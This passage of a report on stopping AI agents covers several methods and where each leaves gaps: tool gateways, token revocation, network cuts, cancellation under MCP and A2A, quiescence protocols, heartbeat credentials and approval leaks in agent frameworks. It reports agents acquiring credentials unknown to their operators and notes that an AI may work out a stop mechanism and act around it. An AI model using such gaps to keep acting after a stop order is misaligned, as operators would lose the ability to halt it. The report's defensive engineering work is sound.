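A tool gateway lets the shop leave the agent running but refuse its tool calls. It can refuse only some calls, such as refunds, and still let the agent look up orders and tell customers that a colleague will reply. The agent's memory and files also stay in place for an investigation. But the agent keeps running up model charges, and it can still use any tool that doesn't go through the gateway, such as a command line on its own machine.

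Revoking credentials blocks a stolen token wherever the thief uses it, although some services keep accepting the token for a while. Other credentials may remain valid, such as a second token that the refund agent obtained in exchange for its own to give to a courier service. A service that checked the token when it accepted a job may also do the work without checking it again.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, reports that agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. A complete revocation would have to include these, but they won't be on the operator's list.

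Cutting the network avoids the need for that list, at least for an agent on one known server. A cloud customer can usually do it by changing a firewall rule. Local programs keep running, though, and software often retries failed requests, so a blocked refund may go out when the connection returns. The operator should therefore kill the agent or clear its pending requests before reconnecting the server. Colgan and colleagues explain that if the company running the server won't cooperate, outsiders would have to reach many private parties, including internet exchanges and the companies that carry traffic between networks, and that any path they missed would be a problem.

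### Withdrawing the model or the machines

A model provider can disable one customer's access key, close the account or withdraw the model from everyone. The harness then gets no further actions from that model, and the provider doesn't have to find the servers the harness runs on. But a harness may switch to a backup model from another company, and a business that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't need the provider. Nightly scripts the agent wrote will also keep running without a model.

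Withdrawing a whole model affects people who have nothing to do with the incident. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Disabling the refund agent's key would affect only the shop.

The last option is to switch off the machines. A data-centre operator can do this directly, but if the operator refuses or cannot be reached, outsiders would have to cut the electricity supply. Colgan and colleagues make this the last step in their own sequence of responses because it is the least precise and the costliest. It may also fail, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut off their grid power. The right building could also be hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing power than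 training one, so the possible sites are more numerous, smaller and less visible.

A broad stop can leave some actions running. Even if the shop's data centre shut down, the payment company could still process a refund already in its queue. Refusing the refund at the payment service would stop the payment the shop is worried about and disrupt much less.

### Pauses, controlled stops and immediate stops

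Stops also differ in how much they let the agent finish. Industrial engineers have a useful classification in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, describes its three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately, so the machine stops in an uncontrolled way.
- Category 1 first brings the machine to a safe state under power and then cuts the power.
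- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergencies, but category 2 is only for changing the machine's mode of operation. For an agent, the equivalent of category 2 is a pause, in which the harness waits but keeps its memory, its place in the task and its credentials. A pause is convenient when an agent needs a manager's approval for a large refund. It is risky in an emergency because a fault in the harness or a mistaken click can restart the agent with all its permissions.

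Killing the process without warning corresponds to category 0. This is safe if nothing is in progress, but it can do harm if the agent is halfway through a job. Suppose the harness sends the $40 kettle refund to the payment service, and the operator kills the process before it marks the order as refunded. The customer has the money, but the order record still shows a refund owing, so a restarted agent could pay again. Killing an agent while it moves a customer database to a new system could do worse damage, leaving some records in the old system, some in the new one and a few in neither.

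Perez contrasts an escalator, which is generally safe to stop at once, with a process plant, where engineers have to shut the equipment down in sequence. Perez also notes that even when a US federal court halts a workplace operation that poses an imminent danger, the work must end "in a safe and orderly manner".

A controlled stop for the refund agent, modelled on category 1, could work like this:

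1. The gateway immediately refuses all new refunds.
2. The harness gets 30 seconds to record any refund that it has already paid and to save a list of open tickets.
3. When the 30 seconds are up, the shop revokes the agent's token and kills its process, whether or not the harness has finished.

The gateway and the deadline make this an enforced stop. Enforcement matters because, as Perez points out, an AI system, unlike earlier machinery, may work out how the stop mechanism operates and act around it. If the shop suspects that someone has altered the SDK, it should cut the agent off immediately instead of allowing it the 30 seconds, then repair the order records by hand.

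Some preparation makes an immediate stop less harmful. The harness can give each refund a unique number, so the payment service recognises and refuses a second attempt. It can also log each action before taking it, so staff know where to look after a crash. An external gate like the one Khan built can block further effects, but it does not undo the requests already completed in an operation that takes several.

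*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to provide a similar range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating or terminating it. Deployers would decide in advance how serious a problem must be to trigger each one. The paper also makes whoever controls the environment where the agent runs responsible for stopping it and, when necessary, reversing its effects. For the shop, that would mean recovering wrongly paid refunds.

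Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, a page from a maker of electric motors, explains that one person triggers an emergency stop by hand. That works because a machine generally needs its power supply to keep moving. An agent, unlike a machine, acts through permissions. It can give those permissions to other programs and companies, which continue to act after its own process has ended.

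### Work that outlives the agent

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or use an agent's authority. Examples include a queued job, a timer that retries failed refunds, and a webhook. A webhook is an address that an outside service calls when something happens, such as a courier confirming a return. A carrier can also be a credential that the agent obtained with its original token, or a reservation, in which the payment service has set money aside but not yet sent it.

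Sub-agents are carriers that can create more carriers. The second agent that checks the courier's records, for example, might hand part of its job to a third. The operator who kills the refund agent's process may not know that the third agent exists. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a similar chain in which the first agent becomes compromised while the other two keep valid credentials. A gateway that checks only the third agent's identity and permissions would let its next request through.

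The proposed gateway also checks the agents above each agent in the delegation chain. Each agent *i* has a set of permissions *Dᵢ* that others delegated to it, and a set *Eᵢ(t)* that it may use at time *t*. The rule *Eᵢ(t) ⊆ Dᵢ* prevents an agent from using permissions it never received. If the first agent is compromised, the gateway can shrink *Eᵢ(t)* for the agents below that agent without waiting for anyone to revoke their credentials. It does not restrict agents on unrelated branches, and it refuses any request for which it lacks the necessary security information.

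A compromise can also affect agents further up the chain. If the third agent reads a malicious web page, the gateway can re-evaluate what the agents above it may do in the same task, since they will use the third agent's answer. Khan and Syed work through examples of these decisions but do not test them in a running system. Their design depends on a separate tool to detect the compromise and on every protected action going through the gateway.

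### Cancelling a task over MCP or A2A

When an agent has handed work to another company's system, the agent's operator usually can't kill the process there. The operator can only send a cancellation request, and the protocol determines how the other system must respond.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has separate rules for ordinary tool calls and long tasks. When a server receives a cancellation notice for an ordinary call, it should stop processing, but it may ignore the notice if it cannot cancel that request. Over a web connection, the agent's side cancels by closing the connection, so the server must also treat a dropped connection as a cancellation.

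The rules guarantee less for long tasks. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, the server must acknowledge a cancellation but does not have to stop the work. The task's status may stay at "working" after the acknowledgement and may end as "completed". The Agentic AI Foundation also describes cancellation in the protocol's 28 July 2026 version as "non-guaranteed".

In A2A, the server tries to cancel the task and returns its updated status. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* warns that cancellation may fail if the task has already finished or reached a stage where the server cannot cancel it. The server can then reply with an error, which at least tells the operator that the cancellation failed.

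A lack of updates after a cancellation doesn't prove that the task has stopped. MCP allows the program that sent the request to delete all its records of the task immediately. Google Cloud's *Method* page for cancelling A2A tasks tells developers to expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation. In both cases, a shop's dashboard could stop showing updates while the remote system finishes a refund.

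Zhu and Wang defend the cautious wording of both protocols. Remote work may become irreversible before a cancellation arrives, so a protocol can't guarantee stopping it every time. The operator should keep requesting the task's status and also check the payment service's own records.

### A worker with two sources of authority

In Zhu and Wang's case of a queued message that remains after an agent is stopped, two separate sources have authorised the remote worker that reads the message. In the shop, the worker could be a program that makes payments. Customer service (source A) authorises it to pay any refund that the refund agent approves, and the finance department (source B) authorises it to pay refunds on recalled products.

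The refund agent, acting under A, asks the payment service to set aside $40 and queues a message telling the worker to complete the refund. The operator then receives confirmation that the cancellation succeeded, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. A minute later the worker reads the message and pays the $40.

All three signs were accurate. The reply showed that a server had accepted the cancellation, and the exit showed that one process had ended. The revocation showed that the issuer no longer honoured the token, but the payment service had already checked the token when it set the money aside and did not check it again. Even together, the three signs do not cover the message, the reservation or the worker.

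The operator could kill the worker as well. This would stop the refund, but it would also stop the payments for recalled products, which the finance department still wants made. If the operator leaves the worker running, the worker could use its valid permission from finance to pay the agent's refund. The shop needs to stop everything that depends on A, wherever it is, and nothing else. Zhu and Wang call this root-scoped quiescence. A root is a source of authority, and it is quiescent when nothing can use it to commit a new effect.

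Some work could continue under the other source after A ends. If the kettle has been recalled, either department's permission is enough for the refund, so the refund has two sufficient sets, {A} and {B}. The worker may still pay it after A ends, but only after getting fresh approval under B for exactly the same refund. A large refund that needs both departments' permission has only one sufficient set, {A, B}, so it has to stop when A ends.

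### Proving that the work has stopped

Zhu and Wang's protocol gives each source of authority a version number. Suppose customer service's permission is at version 7. Applied to the shop, the protocol would work as follows:

1. A central ledger retires version 7. Nobody can issue new tokens or delegate more work under it, although work that already has permission may still get through.
2. A coordinator identifies every job, credential, timer and reservation whose recorded permission includes version 7.
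3. Each service that can produce an effect puts up a fence, meaning that it refuses every later request that relies on version 7. It also writes a receipt for each relevant request that it accepted before the fence went up.
4. The services account for every message between them. Each message has its own identifier, and the records must show that the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it or it expired.
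5. Each service signs a report, and a separate verifier combines the reports into a verdict.

The fourth step is necessary because two services' reports can each be accurate when made and still miss a live refund. One service may report that it has no messages waiting to go out, then immediately send the refund message. The next service may report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Counting messages would not be enough either, since one missing message and one duplicate could cancel out.

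The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every fence is up and the reports account for all the relevant work. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still live, such as an open job. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The verifier never treats a timeout as success, so if the payment service stops responding, the shop may have to wait indefinitely. A "quiescent" verdict does not mean that refunds the payment service accepted before the fence went up have been reversed.

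Zhu and Wang tested a version of the protocol in 17 cases on a local system. The most informative cases kept the timing the same and changed only the method of stopping. In each, a worker process had a job ready before the stop, acknowledged the cancellation and then tried to run the job anyway.

| Method of stopping | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
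| Retiring the authority without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Retiring the authority and putting up a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a process still holding old data | 1 | Refused |

The results support putting the final check where the effect happens. Retiring the authority stopped new work from getting permission, but only the fence stopped the job that already had permission. Of the other ten cases, two lacked necessary evidence and received "indeterminate", and two had unfinished work and received "not quiescent". The remaining six covered matters such as switching to a second source of authority and accounting for requests accepted before the fence.

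All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records they had falsified. This is good evidence that the program follows its own rules. But the effects were harmless entries in a local record, and no real payment company, MCP server or A2A agent took part. The test also did not measure process exit or token revocation. The argument against relying on those comes from the reasoning in the worker example, which is convincing without a measurement.

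The protocol's proof assumes that the shop has registered every route by which the old authority could produce an effect. If a registered service cannot list its pending work or put up a fence, the verdict is "indeterminate". An unregistered route is more dangerous because the verifier doesn't check it. A forgotten script with an old payment key could keep sending refunds after a verdict of "quiescent". The credentials that Colgan and colleagues describe, which agents acquired without their operators' knowledge, would create this kind of gap.

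The shop would also need its payment company to support the fence. If it won't, the shop could keep the only payment key inside its own gateway and put the fence there. Every new refund would then have to pass through the gateway, including those from the queue and the nightly timer. Staff would still have to check the payment company's pending refunds for any the gateway let through before the stop.

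## How much an agent can do after a stop order is given

Some refunds will get through between the shop's stop order and the gateway's first refusal. The number depends on how long the order takes to take effect and how fast the agent works. A clerk whose access lasts a minute too long might issue one more refund, while an agent that makes 100 calls a second could make 6,000 calls in that minute.

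In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Vladyslav Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, works out limits on how many calls an agent could make after the issuer of its token has revoked its access. The idea comes from processor design. Several processors may each keep a copy of the same value from memory, and a copy goes stale when another processor changes the value. A token is likewise a copy of a permission that was correct when the issuer made it. Parakhin works out the limit for each of four ways of dealing with stale copies.

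### Four bounds on late calls

Suppose an agent makes *v* calls per unit of time and the issuer sends the revocation immediately. The agent continues until the message arrives, so with a network delay of *d*, it can make at most *v × d* more calls.

Some systems instead check the credential with the issuer at regular intervals. In the worst case, a revocation comes just after a check, and the agent keeps working for the whole interval, *c*, plus the network delay, *d*, so the bound is *v × (d + c)*.

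If no service checks whether a token has been revoked, the token works until it expires. Even if the issuer revokes it just after creating it, the agent can use it for almost the full token lifetime, *L*, and make up to *v × L* calls, where *v* is the agent's call rate.

A credential can also have a limit on uses. If it allows *n* calls and the agent has made *k* of them when the issuer revokes its access, the agent can make *n − k* more before it needs a new credential, which the issuer will refuse. Since *k* may be zero, the agent can make at most *n* calls after the revocation. This limit doesn't depend on the agent's speed, because a faster agent only reaches it sooner.

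Parakhin simulated one agent that synchronises sales records at 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The issuer revoked the agent's access at tick 0.

| How the agent loses access | Bound | Setting | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate invalidation | *v × d* | Delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| Periodic checks | *v × (d + c)* | Delay of 1 tick, check every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
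| Expiry | *v × L* | Lifetime of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Limited uses | *n* | 50 uses | 50 |

The figure for periodic checks uses a network delay of one tick, although the scenario's stated delay is five. With five, the formula gives 2,800. Each method gave the same result in all ten runs because nothing in the scenario was random. The exact match with the formulas shows that the program implements them, but it doesn't show how a real identity system would perform when messages get lost and servers stall.

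The ranking also changes with the circumstances. In a second scenario, ten slower agents at a bank shared a chain of delegated permissions, and each credential allowed 60 uses. The use limit let through 32.3 late calls on average, slightly more than the 29.9 under expiry. Expiry did well partly because the tokens lasted 120 ticks and the revocation came at tick 100, when they had only about 20 ticks left.

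In a third scenario, a monitor revoked access automatically after spotting a burst of activity. Immediate invalidation let through 108 calls and periodic checks only 10.8. The agents under periodic checks kept their access for 1.9 ticks on average, although the stated network delay was ten ticks, so the simulated checks evidently didn't incur that delay. I would not choose periodic checks on the strength of this result. -->

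For a slow agent, a short token lifetime can be the tighter limit. The refund agent from earlier sends one bad refund every ten seconds, so a five-minute token would allow 30 late refunds, while a 50-use credential would allow 50. A slow agent could also keep an unused credential for weeks, so a use limit needs an expiry date as well. With both limits, the maximum number of late actions is the smaller of *n* and *v × L*.

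### What a use limit leaves open

The bound of *n* applies to each credential separately. If the refund agent holds a credential with 50 uses and gives five sub-agents credentials with 50 uses each, the six agents can make 300 calls after a revocation. Parakhin acknowledges that the total for a delegation chain can exceed the bound for one credential. The issuer could prevent this by requiring an agent to divide its own uses with its sub-agents. An agent with 50 uses could then keep ten and give eight to each of five sub-agents, and the total would stay at 50.

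The proof also requires something to count the uses correctly. In the simulation, the agent keeps its own count and asks for a new credential when the count reaches zero. An attacker who can edit the SDK can disable this count, just as they can disable an SDK's self-check, so the gateway or the payment service should keep the count instead.

A use limit is harder to enforce across several gateways. If each gateway keeps its own count, an agent could use its full allowance at every one. The gateways could share a single counter, but then every call involves a network request, and that request could also check whether the issuer has revoked the credential. A use limit saves the most network requests when one gateway handles all the calls and can count them locally.

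Renewing credentials also delays some calls. One call in 50 has to wait for a renewal if each credential allows 50 uses, and one in ten if it allows ten.

Even a correct count limits only the number of calls, and an attacker can choose the most harmful ones. For example, fifty refunds of $499 come to $24,950. Revocation also does not remove what the agent has already learned. Parakhin notes that an agent that has read 50 customer records still has them in its context.

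### Documented delays in a real identity system

Microsoft publishes enough detail about Entra, its cloud identity service, to put real numbers into the formulas. By default, Entra gives each access token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*. For most applications, customers can set the lifetime to between ten minutes and a day.

Entra can also end some tokens early through continuous access evaluation. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) contrasts this feature with the older approach, in which a service has to ask the issuer about a token's status. Entra instead notifies participating services when, for example, an administrator disables an account. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, the goal is near real time, but a notice can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies and group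 membership can take up to a day.

The table shows the effect of these delays if the refund agent issues six bad refunds a minute and the service paying the refunds accepts Entra tokens.

| What ends the agent's access | Documented delay | Bad refunds in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a token with the shortest lifetime a customer can set | 10 minutes | 60 |
| A revocation notice to a participating service | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 90 |
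| Expiry of an ordinary token | 60–90 minutes | 360–540 |
| A change of policy or group membership | Up to a day | Up to 8,640 |
| Expiry of a long-lived token, if no notice arrives | Up to 28 hours | Up to 10,080 |

These are worst cases. If a stop order comes at a random moment, an ordinary token will on average be about halfway through its life, which still leaves the agent time for about 200 refunds.

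The 15-minute row probably doesn't apply to the refund agent. For software identities, early revocation works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's own services, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. The developer also has to opt in. A payment service outside Microsoft Graph would keep accepting the token until it expired, so the shop should plan for 360 to 540 late refunds, or $14,400 to $21,600 at $40 each.

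Early revocation can be useful for agents where it works. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks an application's identity as compromised. Entra then revokes the application's access early if its tokens carry the claim showing support for the feature. Five days later, the same publication's *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) looked more closely at the coverage and called the overall picture "considerably less rosy" than Microsoft's version.

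Managed identities, the accounts that Microsoft's cloud creates for programs so that developers needn't handle passwords, are a particular problem. They suit agents well, but they don't support early revocation or adjustable token lifetimes. The edition of Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* for its cloud in China says that the infrastructure caches their tokens for around 24 hours and that customers cannot force an early refresh. Removing such an agent from a group with access to the refund system may therefore take hours to take effect.

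Deleting an agent's identity doesn't invalidate tokens that were already issued, according to *Managed Identities Faq* (2026) from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Removing the identity's role may be faster. Sumarigo-MSFT (2024), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, said that removing a role can take up to ten minutes to take effect.

Microsoft now also offers identities made for agents. An administrator can disable one, which stops it from receiving tokens and authenticating, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities*. Blocking new tokens may not cancel those the agent already has, so the shop should test what happens to an existing token before relying on this control.

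Shorter-lived tokens would reduce most of these numbers, but Microsoft tried them and found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. It instead combined early revocation with longer-lived tokens, which last up to 28 hours. This works well as long as the revocation notices arrive. If one is lost, the agent may keep its access many times longer than it would with an ordinary token.

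### Making the effect wait for the revocation

If the shop can't speed up revocation, it can delay refunds instead. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that trades on a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows one block at a time. The agent submits a $50,000 trade, which must wait 64 blocks. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner revokes the agent's authority five blocks after submission, the revocation is final at block 25. The ledger checks the agent's authority again at block 64 and rejects the trade.

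A revocation at block 50 would become final only at about block 70, which is too late. The waiting period therefore has to cover both the time the owner needs to notice the problem and the time the revocation takes to become final.

The same applies to the shop's one-hour hold on refunds. If the program that releases refunds checks only whether the agent's token has expired, a 90-minute token could still be valid when the hour is up, and the refund would go out despite the revocation. The hold works if the program checks the token's current status with the issuer, or if the shop can stop the queue itself.

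### Six stages from revocation to prevention

The bound for immediate invalidation holds only if the revocation reaches every gateway. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, examine what happens when it gets only part of the way. They divide the process into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The sender places a signed notice in its queue.
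- **C2:** The receiver acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** The receiver verifies the notice and stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway on an agreed list starts refusing the agent and issues a receipt.
- **C5:** No forbidden effect passes through any of those gateways during an agreed period.

A revocation counts as complete when the issuer has recorded it and both C4 and C5 hold for every gateway on the list. Evidence for C5 has to come from where the effects happen, such as the payment company's records, because a gateway's report of a refusal could be wrong.

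Liu and colleagues prove that C0 to C3 alone can never establish completion. Two cases can have identical records up to C3. In the first, every gateway receives the revocation and refuses the agent. In the second, the receiver's message to one gateway is lost, and that gateway lets a refund through. Anyone who sees only the records up to C3 must give the same answer about completion in both cases, so the answer will be wrong in one of them.

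The proof is short and hard to dispute, but someone who knows that messages always arrive within a certain time, or that gateways refuse calls when they lose contact, can conclude more from the same records.

### A revocation received, stored and not enforced

Liu and colleagues measured the consequences on 16 servers in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, and two others received revocation notices and passed them on, each to four gateways. The other six ran the identity system, the workload, the fault control and the services that wrote files and database rows. The test used 225 calls, each of which would create one file or one row.

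The researchers then blocked the second receiver's connection to its four gateways and left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the process had reached C3. The revocation never reached its gateways, which let through all 112 calls sent to them, and all of those calls took effect. The first receiver's gateways rejected the other 113.

Without the fault, the gateways refused all 225 calls, and they did so again after the researchers restored the connection. Liu and colleagues repeated this sequence 30 times, then another 30 times on a second set of servers, and got the same counts every time. They changed only that connection and counted the files and rows independently, so the experiment is convincing evidence of where the failure occurred.

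The researchers introduced the fault deliberately, and 49.78% of calls got through because half of the eight gateways depended on the broken connection. If only two had depended on it, about a quarter of the calls would have got through. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how often such failures happen. The 60 repetitions show that the result is reproducible, but they are not observations of companies revoking access.

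The failure also occurs outside the researchers' own gateway program. They repeated the test on one machine with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for deciding which requests to allow. When they cut off the copy that controlled file access, it let through all 112 of its calls, while the copy that controlled the database refused all 113 of its own.

### The same fault with a live agent

Those tests replayed a fixed list of calls. A real agent reacts to a refusal, so Liu and colleagues also tested an existing agent program with GPT-4.1 mini. The agent worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. After its first tool call, the researchers revoked its access and waited until both receivers had verified the notice before letting it continue.

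| | Revocation reached the gateways | Revocation stopped at the receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent made about 19 more calls per active run when the revocation failed, but only about two when it worked, because it gave up after meeting refusals. The two totals therefore can't show how many calls the gateways would have blocked, since refusals also changed how much the agent tried to do. Many of the 344 calls only read data, which is one reason there were fewer effects than calls.

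The test was small and used a model that is weak by current standards. Across all 60 runs, including 20 without any revocation, the agent completed only four tasks by the benchmark's criteria. A more capable agent might look for another route after a refusal. But the model's ability hardly affects the main result, because a gateway that hasn't received a revocation will accept calls from any agent.

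An identity provider's dashboard can correctly show "delivered" at C2 while half the gateways are still open. Before showing "stopped" for the refund agent, the shop would need to get a receipt from each gateway and check the payment company's records. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that works this way. It reports a violation if any effect gets through, and a late receipt cannot erase that report. Like Zhu and Wang's verifier, it covers only registered gateways.

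The monitor was also more cautious than simpler rules in eight constructed cases, only one of which was truly complete. A rule that accepted C3 as completion was wrong in the other seven, and one that accepted C4 was wrong in five, while the monitor made no mistakes. Because the monitor's developers wrote the cases, the scores are more useful for showing how the rules differ than for predicting performance elsewhere.

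A missing receipt should also trigger another delivery attempt. In one test, the identity system treated a notice as delivered once the receiver acknowledged it, and stopped holding it for collection. A second delivery route would not have recovered that notice, because nothing prompted the sender to resend it.

### Whether to refuse or allow when contact is lost

The cut-off gateways failed open, meaning they kept using a stored permission for the agent when no updates arrived. If they had failed closed, they would have refused the agent and every honest agent too.

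Network faults may coincide with stop orders more often than chance would suggest. An attacker can cut the connection deliberately, and an overloaded network may fail during the same incident that makes a stop necessary.

If the agents fail closed instead, an attacker can stop the shop's whole refund service by blocking the connection, without compromising any agent. An automatic stop can also be slow to undo. Microsoft reports that after an administrator disables and re-enables a user, Exchange Online, its email service, typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the account again.

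Liu and colleagues compared ten ways of distributing revocations in a simulation of 1,000 gateways, a fifth of which had their notices suppressed. Making gateways check with the issuer on every request, and refuse if it didn't answer, blocked a fifth of legitimate service and took 600 messages per gateway. It worked better to have the issuer send notices directly and let gateways recover missed ones from each other or from a shared log. This combination let through fewer than one late call per gateway, blocked no legitimate service and took about eight messages per gateway.

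When the simulation suppressed half the notices, the combination still let through fewer than two late calls per gateway, but it exceeded the preset limit on messages. The simulation uses simplified models of each method, so the comparison is more useful for showing the trade-off than for choosing a product. Recovery also needs some working connection, because a gateway that is completely cut off can't receive new information under any protocol.

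The researchers don't recommend one policy for every application, and the shop can likewise set different policies for different requests. During a fault, its gateway could keep answering questions about orders but refuse refunds. If customers can't wait, it could apply the use limit to the outage and allow, say, five refunds before refusing the rest. The worst case is then five late refunds per gateway, as long as the count resets only after the gateway has communicated with the issuer again. Otherwise an attacker could break the connection repeatedly and get five more refunds each time.

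### Heartbeats that keep an agent's access alive

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. Many systems use heartbeats only for monitoring. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), for example, a server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence. The label does not change what the agent may do, so an agent that has lost contact with the status server could still be issuing refunds.

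Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, makes sub-agents' access depend on a heartbeat from their parent agent. The parent signs a new heartbeat every ten seconds and sends it to its sub-agents, which must attach a recent one to every request. The service that receives it checks the signature with a stored public key and the age with its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact anyone. When the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents lose their access.

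With the recommended settings, the parent's last heartbeat expires at most 40 seconds after the parent stops, plus any clock error. Each heartbeat carries the number of the ten-second period in which the parent signed it, and a service accepts it during that period and the next three. If the parent signs at the start of a period and stops just afterwards, the heartbeat works for almost 40 more seconds. The limit is *W + h + ε*, where *W* is the maximum age of 30 seconds, *h* is the ten-second interval and *ε* is the clock error.

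If sub-agents together send six bad refunds a minute, a 40-second limit allows four more after the stop order. As with any time limit, the number still grows with speed, and at 100 calls a second it would be 4,000.

Deochake tested the design with five sub-agents running GPT-4o mini. After the parent's shutdown, sub-agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds they were observed. Sub-agents with heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the difference came from how long their access lasted. At that rate, the sub-agents with ordinary tokens could have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired.

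The 90-fold improvement Deochake reports compares 40 seconds with an hour. Against a five-minute token, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. The heartbeat also has another advantage over short-lived tokens, because sub-agents don't have to keep asking a central issuer for new ones.

The design also provides the kind of assumption that Liu and colleagues' proof allows. If every service enforces the heartbeat rule and has an accurate clock, the operator can infer after 40 seconds that access has ended, even without a reply. That inference covers only new requests to services that have adopted the rule.

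### What heartbeats cost

Heartbeat credentials fail closed, so lost messages can stop honest agents. In Deochake's simulation of 100 sub-agents, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when 10% of heartbeats were lost at random, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. A sub-agent loses access only after missing several heartbeats in a row, which is unlikely when the losses are independent.

Real outages are rarely so mild. If the connection fails completely, every sub-agent behind it stops within 40 seconds. In another of Deochake's simulations, each agent passed heartbeats on to three random neighbours. Services refused 10.8% of legitimate requests because about that share of the agents had no route to the source at all. With five neighbours, the refusals disappeared.

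Operators can let a parent prepare heartbeats in advance or allow a grace period, but both also give a runaway sub-agent more time. A grace period of three extra intervals would raise the limit from 40 to 70 seconds. A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow has the same effect, because it underestimates the age of heartbeats. A fast clock makes the service refuse legitimate agents instead.

The most important weakness is that a misled or badly behaved parent can keep sending heartbeats, because a heartbeat shows only that the parent is running. Somebody still has to notice the problem and shut the parent down. An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can continue producing heartbeats after the shutdown, and the services must then be told over the network to reject that key. Deochake proposes keeping the key in protected hardware, but altered software on a running parent could still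 request signatures from the hardware. The shop would therefore do better to have a separate service sign the heartbeats and to put the stop control there.

A simpler safeguard is to give every agent a maximum running time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such limits for agents that have lost their parent, along with caps on the number of sub-agents and the rate of their calls. If a forgotten branch of the refund system had ten minutes left to run and a cap of six refunds a minute across all its sub-agents, it could send at most 60 more refunds, provided the platform enforced both limits from outside the agents.

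## Tests of the stop controls in agent frameworks

Limits enforced from outside an agent take effort to set up, but agent frameworks come with their own controls. Most offer an approval step before a sensitive action, a way to cancel a run and a time limit. In July 2026 Khan tested whether these controls stop an agent's actions, and none of the six frameworks in the study passed every test.

### What the study tested

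Khan began with four things that an operator would expect:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions (those meant to wait for a person's decision) takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

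No framework formally makes these promises. Khan inferred them from the controls' names, their documentation and common advice to developers, and describes the failures as a mismatch with expectations, not necessarily as bugs. The inference is reasonable. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, tells developers that its approval function can "pause graph execution". A graph is a workflow of connected steps, so a reader could easily think the whole workflow pauses.

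The framework tests used no language model. Each was a tiny program with a few ordinary functions, one stop control and a log of when each action took effect. The stop controls belong to the framework, so a model would only have added random variation. Khan decided before each test what would count as a failure, and got the same results in at least three separate computing environments. These results are strong evidence that the failures can happen, but the tests don't measure how often they do.

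### How an action gets past an approval request

Suppose a customer wants $600 back for a broken oven. In one turn, the model requests two actions, a refund that needs a manager's approval and an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The developer assumed that the email would also wait for the manager.

1. The framework starts both calls in the same step.
2. The refund call asks for approval and pauses.
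3. The email call carries on, and the mail service sends the message.
4. The step ends, and the framework shows the manager the request.
5. The manager rejects the refund. The shop keeps its $600, but the customer has a written promise of the money.

Khan calls this a sibling leak because the two calls belong to the same step. A faster response from the manager wouldn't prevent it, since the email goes out before anyone sees the request. Khan tried five pause lengths in LangGraph, from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each. The second action took effect during the pause in every run.

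To find out when the leak occurs, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows of three to eight steps, each with one approval request.

| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same step as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval request on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The approval request reliably held back every step that came after it. In LangGraph, the shop could therefore prevent the leak by sending the email only after the approval, which would delay it slightly. It could also put a separate approval request on the email, since LangGraph lets parallel branches pause at the same time. In fairness to the frameworks, the developer never asked for the email to wait, but a developer who trusts the word "pause" might not realise that they had to ask.

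### Results by framework

Khan chose the frameworks to cover four ways of scheduling an agent's work. LangGraph appears twice because its Python and JavaScript versions share a design but run on different systems.

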